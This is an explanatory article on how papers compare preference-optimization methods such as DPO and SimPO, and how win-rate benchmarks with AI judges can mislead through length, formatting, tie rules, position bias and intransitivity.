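# Reporting practices that make alignment method comparisons hard to trust

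## How a preference-optimization paper compares methods

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred to the other, to make the model more likely to produce answers of the preferred kind. Researchers have proposed many methods for this stage, and a paper that introduces a new method usually claims that the method beats older ones. Most of the evidence is win rates. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge, typically another language model, prefers a model's answer to an opponent's, with ties usually counting as half. How well a win rate supports the claim depends on decisions the researchers make well before they report it.

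Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before preference optimization. In SFT, the model learns the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions by imitating example answers. Preference optimization then starts from the resulting SFT model. Lambert describes this later stage as working largely on style and on preferences that are hard to quantify.

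Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons for training on pairs: qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their example, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second, and the pair records that choice.

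### Losses that differ by a term

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y_w$ the preferred ("winning") answer and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. Many methods begin with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and ties the probability of a preference to the difference between two rewards:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

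Equal rewards give a probability of one half. The older approach fits a separate reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model against it by reinforcement learning. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, skips the separate model by expressing the reward through the language model itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, d(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad d(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

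Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the answer $y$. The probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ comes from the reference model, a frozen model that is usually the SFT model. The difference $d(x,y)$ is positive when the model in training finds the answer more probable than the reference model does. The researcher sets the positive constant $\beta$. The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the DPO loss, the quantity that training drives down, for a single pair:

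$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(x,y_w) - d(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

If the two models start out identical, $d$ is initially zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises under the trained model relative to the reference model.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, saw a mismatch in this. No reference model is present when a language model writes text; what roughly guides the writing is the average log-probability of its tokens, the word pieces that a model reads and produces. After DPO training, they found, the preferred answer had the higher average in only about half of the training pairs. Their own loss uses that average directly:

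$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The length $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, and $\gamma$ is a target margin between the two scores. Unlike DPO, SimPO has no reference model. Both methods use $\beta$, but on different scales. Meng and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.1 for DPO and from 2.0 to 2.5 for SimPO.

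Other methods differ just as little. R-DPO adds a length correction, $\alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|$, inside the $\sigma$ of the DPO loss, with its own constant $\alpha$. Like SimPO, CPO has no reference model, but it omits SimPO's division by length and its margin, and adds a term for imitating the preferred answer. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a term for how much higher the preferred answer was rated, and *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps DPO's loss but lets $\beta$ change during training. *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, fits most methods of this family under one general objective. Comparing two of them therefore often tests a small change, and a difference elsewhere in the procedure could outweigh its effect.

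### From a starting model to a table

Meng and colleagues published their procedure in unusual detail, along with code and trained models, so readers can follow one of their four experiments from start to finish. The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The researchers call it the SFT model for simplicity, but note that it may also have had preference training.

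The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, and PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, scored them. The top-scoring answer became $y_w$ and the lowest-scoring one $y_l$, so no person chose between the answers in these pairs.

They then trained the starting model separately with SimPO and with eight older methods. Every run used batches of 128 and a single pass over the data. For each method, they tried four values of the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, along with settings specific to that method, and reported the best result. This search may not give every method an equal chance.

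Each trained model then answered the benchmark prompts. On AlpacaEval 2 it sampled at a temperature of 0.9, which leaves considerable randomness in the choice of words. On Arena-Hard it always chose the most probable next token. An AI judge compared each answer with one from an opponent model, the same for every tested model, and decided which was better. The results went into a table with ten rows, one for the SFT model and one for each method, and five columns of scores.

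The terms in these tables are easy to confuse. Meng and colleagues use "baseline model" for the fixed opponent, a finished model that nobody trains in the experiment, and "baselines" for the older training methods. The reference model is the frozen model in the DPO loss, and it normally has no part in the evaluation. But Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, call the opponent's answers "reference answers", and in one comparison Viano and colleagues use the actual reference model as the opponent.

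### The three benchmarks

The SimPO paper reports the three benchmarks that had become customary by 2024. "GPT-4 Turbo" in the table means one particular version, gpt-4-1106-preview.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 | 500 | 80 |
| Fixed opponent | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314 | none |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| Score | win rate, raw and length-controlled | win rate | mark from 1 to 10 |

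AlpacaEval 2 draws its prompts from five older datasets. Most of the prompts are short, with an average of 165 characters according to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. Because AI judges tend to favour long answers, the benchmark also has a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to estimate what the result would be if both answers were equally long.

Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. Arena, the organisation behind the site, selected 250 topic clusters with high quality scores and sampled two prompts from each. Most of the resulting prompts are well-defined technical problems. Under the default instructions, which *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reprints, the judge must first write its own answer to the prompt, then compare both candidates' answers with it and correct their mistakes.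 It then weighs how helpful, relevant and concise the two answers are and returns one of five verdicts.

In MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer on its own, without comparing it to another model's. The questions cover eight categories, and each question has a follow-up turn. Meng and colleagues found that the benchmark separates methods poorly. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, all nine methods in the Llama-3-Instruct experiment scored between 6.7 and 7.0, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%.

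### What papers of 2026 use

Two of the models in that table are no longer available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for both gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0314. Losing a model as an opponent matters little because researchers can reuse its stored answers, but a judge model must be available to evaluate new answers.

Researchers have mostly kept the same prompts but changed the judge. Eight method papers dated between February and October 2026 all use AlpacaEval's prompts; at least four also report Arena-Hard, and at least three report MT-Bench. Eight papers is a small sample, but the pattern is clear. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) evaluates on AlpacaEval 2. *S-SPPO* (2026) adds Arena-Hard, keeping version 0.1 to match an earlier paper, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still reports all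 three benchmarks.

The judges vary from paper to paper. Viano and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Khorasani and colleagues used GPT-4.1 on AlpacaEval but kept GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the opponent, and they also used a reward model to judge head-to-head comparisons with DPO. Li and Xu (2026), in *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, used GPT-4 Turbo to judge part of their AlpacaEval 2 results and, because time and budget were limited, used the open model Llama-3.3 70B for the remaining benchmark runs. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) went back to a much older opponent, text-davinci-003. DPO won 95.7% of comparisons against it and SimPO won 95.5%, scores so high that they leave little room to tell two methods apart.

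An AlpacaEval score from 2026 should be reported with the name of its judge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with no further training, has a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge; Li and Xu measured 45.8% with Llama-3.3 70B. Their own method, UIDPO, trailed their reproduction of SimPO by 49.0% to 51.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and led by 63.2% to 60.8% with Llama-3.3 70B. They regard gaps of this size on AlpacaEval 2 as probably random error, which is a fair reading, but a paper that reported only one of the two results would have made one method look better.

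Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation because they could no longer run the original judge. As a check, they used GPT-4.1 to judge the models that Meng and colleagues had released from the Llama-3-Base experiment, where training started from a weaker SFT model. In 2024, that SFT model had scored 3.3% and SimPO 23.4%. Under GPT-4.1, the SFT model scored 26.4%, higher than every preference-optimized model, including SimPO at 20.1% and DPO at 16.3%. The SFT model's score rose so much, about eightfold, that the new judge may not be the only cause. A difference in how the models were run could also have contributed. Whatever the cause, the old and new scores should not be compared in the same table.

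Arena-Hard's successor, Arena-Hard v2.0, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the benchmark's code repository. It is difficult for small models. On its hard prompts, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the opponent, Qu and colleagues measured 9.2% for the same SFT model, 2.3% for DPO and 1.8% for SimPO. *RSI Arena* (2026), in which AI agents do the post-training, uses the new version together with WildBench v2, another benchmark with an AI judge. The older prompts are still the ones commonly used in the eight method papers.

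### The SimPO result

These are four of the ten rows that Meng and colleagues printed for Llama-3-Instruct, with the MT-Bench marks that GPT-4 Turbo gave.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 26.0% | 25.3% | 22.3% | 6.9 |
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% | 7.0 |
| R-DPO | 41.1% | 37.8% | 33.1% | 7.0 |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 40.5% | 33.8% | 7.0 |

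All three methods improve greatly on the starting model in the win-rate columns. The differences among the methods are smaller and vary by column. On the length-controlled measure, SimPO leads R-DPO, the best of the older methods there, by 3.6 percentage points. Its lead is 0.7 points on Arena-Hard, and the two tie on MT-Bench. SimPO and DPO were each compared with a version of GPT-4 rather than with each other, so the reader has to infer their order from the two results.

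*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) offers a rough check. It uses a preference dataset that the SimPO team released for this model, and it reports length-controlled win rates of 44.0% for SimPO and 41.8% for DPO. SimPO still leads, but by 2.2 points rather than the 4.4 that Meng and colleagues reported.

Behind the single figure of 44.7% lie at least these choices:

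- the starting model, here one that Meta had already trained to follow instructions
- the preference pairs, and the small model that labelled them
- the older methods that SimPO had to beat
- the number of settings tried for each method before its best result went into the table
- the number of training runs behind each score
- the temperature at which the trained models wrote their answers
- the 805 prompts
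- the fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo
- the judge, which was GPT-4 Turbo again
- the correction for length
- the difference to put in the abstract, which for AlpacaEval 2 was "up to 6.4 points" and came from a different starting model, Mistral-Base

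## What a win rate measures and what it hides

SimPO's 44.7% began as 805 separate scores, one for each AlpacaEval prompt. For a model $m$ and a fixed opponent $b$, the win rate over $n$ prompts is

$$W(m,b) = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the judge prefers $m$'s answer to prompt $i$, 0 if it prefers $b$'s, and usually ½ for a tie. This sum is an estimate. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) defines the quantity behind it as an average over the prompts and over all the answers each model might write, with human annotators choosing the better one. Papers on preference optimization usually draw one answer per prompt and put an AI judge in the annotators' place. A smaller set of human labels can correct part of the error that this brings in.

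### Ties and answer order

Papers count ties differently. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) follows the usual rule and gives each side half a win. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), which ranks AI research agents, counts a tie as a win for neither side. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) judges each pair twice, once with the answers in each order. It discards pairs with conflicting verdicts and counts the remaining ties as wins for neither side.

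The rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each face the same opponent on 100 prompts:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Tie = half a win | Tie = no win | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 57.1% |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 40 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 52.9% |

Dropping ties also makes close contests look clearer than they are, because ties are more common between closely matched models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median tie rate in human votes of 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% among closely matched pairs. Counting ties as half-votes instead of dropping them cut the tenth-percentile margin from 0.133 to 0.105 and raised the number of votes needed to detect that margin with 90% probability from 186 to 300.

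Tie rates depend heavily on the judge's task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a judge tied 59.8% of 7,000 pairs when it scored each answer separately, and 3.9% of the same pairs when it compared the two answers directly. AlpacaEval 2 allows almost no ties. According to its software documentation (*AlpacaEval*, PyPI), only identical answers earn half a point each.

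The order of the answers can also affect the judge's verdict, and this position bias varies in size and direction. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no lean toward either position, though identical answers make it easy to call a tie. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The same model leaned the other way in *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 273 of the 329 pairs on which its verdict depended on the order.

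No fixed adjustment can remove a bias like that. Researchers either have the judge compare every pair in both orders or, as AlpacaEval does, shuffle the order at random. With both orders, a verdict that reverses counts as a tie. Such verdicts carry little information. On pairs with a known better answer, the four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) were right 47–51% of the time when their verdict reversed with the order, compared with 60–69% when it stayed the same. Both remedies pull win rates toward 50%. If a judge goes by position alone on a fifth of the prompts, models that would otherwise win 60% and 40% score 58% and 42% on average, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16.

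### Hard verdicts, probabilities and margins

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge names the better answer with a single token, and the software records the probability the judge gave to each option, not just its choice. If the judge gave the tested model's answer a probability of 0.55, the prompt adds 0.55 to the sum instead of 1.

An invented example shows why this matters. The first two columns give the probability that the judge prefers each model's answer to the opponent's, with one column per prompt. The last column averages the log-odds of these probabilities, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which magnify differences near 0 and 1.

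| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Hard verdicts | Mean probability | Mean log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 100% | 60.0% | 0.41 |
| Model D | 0.95 | 0.20 | 50% | 57.5% | 0.78 |

Model C wins easily on hard verdicts, wins narrowly on probabilities and loses on log-odds.

None of these scores measures how much better one answer is than another. A probability reflects how certain the judge is, and a judge can be very sure of a trivial difference. An answer that wins because it corrects one comma can score as high as an answer that wins because it avoids recommending a dangerous dose of a medicine. MT-Bench's marks do partly reflect the size of the difference in quality.

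### The argument that only a win rate will do

Despite these losses, the metric has a principled justification. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask which scores for a language model respect preference data without adding outside assumptions. Their score depends on a set of prompts, a source of preferences and an opponent, which they call the "anchor". They place two requirements on it.

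The first, preference-consistency, concerns the simplest case, with one prompt, one possible answer from the model and one from the anchor. Here the score must equal $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that people prefer the model's answer and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. Otherwise a model could score well by giving the answer people like less.

Prevalence-consistency requires a mixture's score to be the average of its components' scores, weighted by how often each component occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 on 70% of occasions and like model 2 on the other 30%, its score must be 0.7 times model 1's score plus 0.3 times model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchors.

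Any model, prompt set and anchor is a mixture of the simplest cases, so the score has to be a weighted average of $h(p)$:

$$\phi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_0}\big[\,h\big(P(y \text{ preferred to } y_0 \mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $x is a prompt, $y$ is the model's answer, and $y_0$ is the anchor's answer. When $h(p)=p$, the score is the ordinary win rate. Zhang and Ranganath prove that every score meeting both requirements has this form.

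Several popular alternatives fail the test. Ranking accuracy measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in a stored pair than to the rejected one, but the model may rarely generate either answer. Average reward amounts to a win rate on the log-odds scale only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and real preferences need not. Under that model, if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, they must prefer A to C with probability 0.78.

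The theorem still leaves the researcher to choose the prompts, the anchor, the judge and $h$. Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, different choices of $h$ or of the anchor can favour different models. The averaging rule also excludes any score based on a model's worst answers. A grounded score depends on the judge's preferences too, so if the judge likes bulleted lists, the score will reward them. The argument is therefore a good reason to report win rates rather than rewards, but a much weaker reason to read a particular win rate as a measure of quality.

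### Correcting for length

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how far length alone could move the raw score. GPT-4 Turbo is the benchmark's own baseline, so it scores 50% against itself by definition. Its win rate rose to 64.3% when it was told to answer with as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when it was told to be concise.

Their length-controlled win rate starts from a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference for the tested model's answer:

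$$q = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{prompt}}\Big)$$

The model term is the general advantage of $m$ over $b$. In the length term, "sd" is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the tanh function flattens out, so an answer that is already far longer gains little from becoming longer still. The prompt term allows for prompts that suit the opponent, with $\gamma_x$ standing for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The calculation then has four steps:

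1. The judge compares the 805 pairs of answers, exactly as for the raw win rate.
2. A joint regression over all models on the leaderboard estimates $\gamma_x$ for every prompt. These values then stay fixed.
3. A separate regression on the tested model's own 805 preferences estimates its model, length and prompt coefficients.
4. The software sets the length difference to zero, predicts the judge's preference on each prompt and averages the predictions.

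Suppose that on a prompt of neutral difficulty, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.5, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. The regression predicts a preference of 49.5%. At equal length, the length term is zero and the prediction drops to 40.1%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's scores under the concise and detailed instructions ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, but with a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, this improvement is plausible but not firmly established. The large reduction in the effect of the verbosity instructions is better evidence for the method.

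The regression does not distinguish padding from useful information, so if longer answers win because they are more informative, it assigns that advantage to the length term and removes it from the score. Soumik tested both cases. When one answer had been cut short, all five judges preferred the complete version in 88–100% of pairs. When one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, Llama 3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaned toward the padded one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly toward the shorter one.

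When a model's answers are all much longer than the opponent's, the length term has almost the same value on every prompt, and the regression has little basis for separating it from the model term. Dubois and colleagues also shrink the length coefficient with a mild penalty, so the regression attributes such differences to the model term first, and the correction for a model with uniformly long answers is probably too weak. They added the penalty to stop people from gaming the score by cutting poor answers to a few characters, which makes the regression attribute those answers' losses to length. Cutting answers this way raised one model's score from 3.7% to 25.9% without the penalty and to 12.2% with it.

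### How the correction reorders SimPO's table

Meng and colleagues deserve credit for printing raw win rates, length-controlled win rates and average answer lengths side by side in their appendix. These rows come from two of their experiments:

| Experiment | Method | Length-controlled | Raw | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct | DPO | 26.8% | 24.9% | 1,808 |
| Mistral-Instruct | CPO | 23.8% | 28.8% | 3,245 |
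| Mistral-Instruct | SimPO | 32.1% | 34.8% | 2,193 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | DPO | 48.2% | 47.5% | 2,000 |
| Llama-3-Instruct v0.2 | SimPO | 53.7% | 47.5% | 1,777 |

Among the nine trained methods in the Mistral-Instruct experiment, CPO ranks second on raw win rate but eighth on length-controlled win rate. It beats DPO by 3.9 points on the first measure and trails it by 3.0 on the second, though the answers and the judge are the same. CPO's answers are more than 50% longer than the GPT-4 Turbo answers they are compared with, which average 2,049 characters in Dubois and colleagues' table. On Arena-Hard v0.1, which had no length correction, CPO also finished ahead of SimPO, by 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues suspected that its longer answers helped.

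Version 0.2 of the Llama-3-Instruct experiment used a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, to label the training pairs. In that version, DPO and SimPO tied exactly on the raw win rate. The length correction added only 0.7 points to DPO's score, because its answers were about as long as the opponent's, but it added 6.2 to SimPO's, because its answers were shorter. SimPO's 5.5-point lead on the corrected win rate therefore comes entirely from the correction. That lead may still reflect a real merit, because users are better off getting an equally good answer in fewer words. Meng and colleagues describe it as an advantage in producing shorter text.

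The SimPO paper reports that SimPO's length-controlled win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, and interprets this as a sign that the method hardly exploits length. The length-controlled rate is higher in three of the four original experiments, but in Mistral-Instruct it is lower, at 32.1% against 34.8%.

A raw win rate compares answers as users would receive them, while a length-controlled win rate estimates the result if length played no part in the judgment. Which is more useful depends on whether the reader counts brevity as part of quality, and readers can't choose between them when a paper reports only one.

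### Style that survives the correction

Matching answers on length doesn't control for formatting. Soumik paired answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. The bias score was the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a judge with no preference would score zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3-70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10.

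People seem to prefer markdown slightly, perhaps because it is easier to read, but the judges seem to favor it more strongly. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average. Four of the five judges chose it in 73–97% of the same pairs. With so few pairs and people, the size of the gap is uncertain.

A judge model can also favor an answer because it looks better supported. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, added source labels and similar citation-like material to answers without changing their substance, so the right verdict was a tie. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the decorated answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not account for the effect, since versions with source labels alone did better than versions that were merely longer. The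 pairs imitate systems that retrieve documents, so the figures do not carry over directly to AlpacaEval's everyday prompts, but they show a stylistic preference that no length correction would catch.

Telling the judge to ignore style can make it miss real differences in quality. Under the strictest instructions, the commercial judges in this study stopped choosing worse answers because of their citations, but they also began to call ties where one answer was better, including on pairs where human annotators had agreed. Their accuracy stayed at 93% or above when one answer was plainly right and the other plainly wrong, so the differences they missed were moderate ones. Many comparisons between preference-optimization methods probably depend on differences of that kind.

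In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), Mikhailov and colleagues compared twelve judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, partly on AlpacaEval prompts. They report that ten of the judges favoured longer answers more often than the annotators did. The annotators saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of their judgments but declared a tie on overall quality in only 13.8%, so people, too, often choose on grounds other than accuracy.

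Human preferences are themselves an imperfect standard. In AlpacaEval's original validation data, crowd workers chose the longer answer 64% of the time when the lengths clearly differed, compared with 68% for the GPT-4 judge. A rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with the majority of workers 62.2% of the time, almost as often as a single worker did (65.7%). The benchmark's developers suspect that this reflects their crowd workers more than people in general. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting also swayed human judges. However, *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) finds that human and AI judges differ on some traits when length is held constant. Three AI judges favoured answers built on concrete structures and measurable processes, which people disfavoured.

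This matters more for preference optimization than for most kinds of training, because preference optimization largely changes style. Meng and colleagues illustrate SimPO's strengths with a prompt asking what language people in Argentina speak. They praise their model's reply as detailed and well formatted, and find GPT-4 Turbo's harder to parse. The SimPO model's reply has a neat numbered list, but one item is partly wrong. It lists "sh" as a possible sound for "c" and "z", when in Argentine Spanish that sound belongs to "ll" and "y". A judge that prioritizes layout could easily miss that error.

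### The standard error of one win rate

The appendix reports SimPO's raw win rate on Llama-3-Instruct as 40.5%, with a "standard deviation" of 1.4. The 1.4 is the standard error of the win rate, which is the typical distance between this estimate and the win rate over unlimited prompts of the same kind.

If every verdict were simply a win or a loss, the textbook formula for a proportion $p$ would apply:

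$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.405 \times 0.595}{805}} \approx 0.017$$

If all 805 preferences were pure wins or losses, a win rate of 40.5% would have a standard error of 1.7 points. AlpacaEval's software gives 1.4 points because it uses the actual spread of the preferences. Many of these are judge probabilities between 0 and 1, which vary less than zeros and ones with the same average. The standard deviation per prompt is therefore about 0.40 instead of 0.49. The usual 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or roughly 37.8% to 43.2%.

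The reported error applies only to the raw win rate. The appendix gives no error for the length-controlled win rate of 44.7%, which depends on estimated regression coefficients. Readers also can't tell whether SimPO really beats DPO by comparing the two models' separate errors, because both models answered the same prompts and a proper test has to use the paired results.

The standard error of 1.4 points already includes some sampling randomness, because the model generated one answer per prompt and chance differences in wording add to the spread across prompts. But all 805 answers came from one trained model, so the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs. A second run with a different seed might have scored a few points higher or lower. The standard error also omits the effects of picking the best of several hyperparameter settings and of using another judge or opponent.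 Adding prompts would not fix any of these omissions. With 80,500 prompts, the standard error would fall to 0.14 points, but any bias the judge has toward markdown would remain.

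## How the choice of opponent changes the ranking

The main reason for comparing every model with one fixed opponent, as the SimPO paper does, is that it requires fewer judgments. Comparing every pair among $k$ models takes $k(k-1)/2$ judgments per prompt. Ten models make 45 pairs, or 36,225 judgments on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. With a fixed opponent, the same ten models need 8,050.

A reader who ranks method A above method B because A did better against opponent C assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to C and C to B will also prefer A to B.

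### How a shared opponent can mislead

Suppose a judge reads answers from three models on 100 prompts and can put the three answers to each prompt in a clear order.

| Prompts | Judge's order, best first | A against B | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | A, B, C | win | win | win |
| 15 | C, A, B | win | loss | loss |
| 30 | B, C, A | loss | loss | win |
| Win rate | | 70% | 55% | 85% |

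A beats both of the other models head-to-head, so it should rank first. But a benchmark with C as the fixed opponent would rank B first, with a win rate of 85% to A's 55%. On the 70 prompts where A's answer is better than B's, the two models either both beat C or both lose to it, so the whole gap between their scores comes from the other 30 prompts, where B beats C and A loses to it.

This judge never contradicts itself, and the overall order (A, then B, then C) is transitive. Transitivity therefore doesn't guarantee that testing models against a fixed opponent ranks them the same way as direct comparisons. That requires strong stochastic transitivity, which means that the winner of a direct comparison does at least as well as the loser against every third model. This condition holds if each model has a single overall strength and nothing else affects its chances. *Pairwise Comparisons without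 Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) notes that intransitivity arises naturally when a contest involves several skills. Model A might explain things better than B but fail on coding prompts that both B and C can handle.

### How often AI judges contradict themselves

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested the assumption that a judge's preferences are transitive, using AlpacaEval's prompts and 20 models from its leaderboard. The judges were GPT-4 Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each judge compared every pair of answers four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. They then took models three at a time and counted the prompts on which the judge's three preferences did not fit any consistent order.

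The count depends heavily on the rule for near-ties. In the main results, any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 is a tie, while an appendix drops that rule.

| Three models compared | GPT-4 Turbo, with near-ties | GPT-4 Turbo, without | GPT-3.5 Turbo, with near-ties | GPT-3.5 Turbo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| One strong, two weaker and close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
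| Two strong and close, one weaker | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The larger figures overstate the problem. Suppose a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.53, A to C with 0.52 and C to B with 0.51. These preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but under the near-tie rule they become one win and two ties, which counts as a violation. Outright cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are much rarer. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, they are most common among closely matched models, and models trained from the same starting model with different methods are usually closely matched.

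GPT-3.5 Turbo's low rate of outright cycles is not evidence of good judgment, since a judge that always chose the longer answer would be perfectly transitive. Position bias affected more than 96% of the prompts GPT-3.5 Turbo judged, and averaging over the two answer orders left many of its preferences close to 0.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, then produced a consistent ranking.

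Answer order accounts for most of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles. For 217 of the 805 prompts in the closely matched group, switching the order didn't change the winner of any of the three comparisons. Only one of these prompts produced a cycle, while the other 588 produced 22. Averaging the results from both orders, instead of picking one order at random, cut violations by 17% to 44%.

When the judge was asked to reason first, fewer verdicts changed with the order of the answers, but the number of cycles in this group rose from 23 to 47, and to 92 when the judge could also declare a tie. Arena-Hard also prompts its judge to reason and allows ties, so its verdicts may be less transitive than AlpacaEval's, although this experiment covered only one group of three models.

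Rates vary on other tasks. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four judges compared summaries from eight systems, and 33–50% of documents had at least one cycle. Eight systems form 56 groups of three, and a single cycle is enough to count a document, so this figure makes the problem sound worse than it is. The literature review in *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) concludes that intransitivity is common and gets worse with weaker judges.

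Most of these contradictions cancel out when a benchmark averages over hundreds of prompts. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the overall win rates of their 20 models, though one appeared when they judged each pair only once, in a random order. Smaller inconsistencies remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were even at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus about 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

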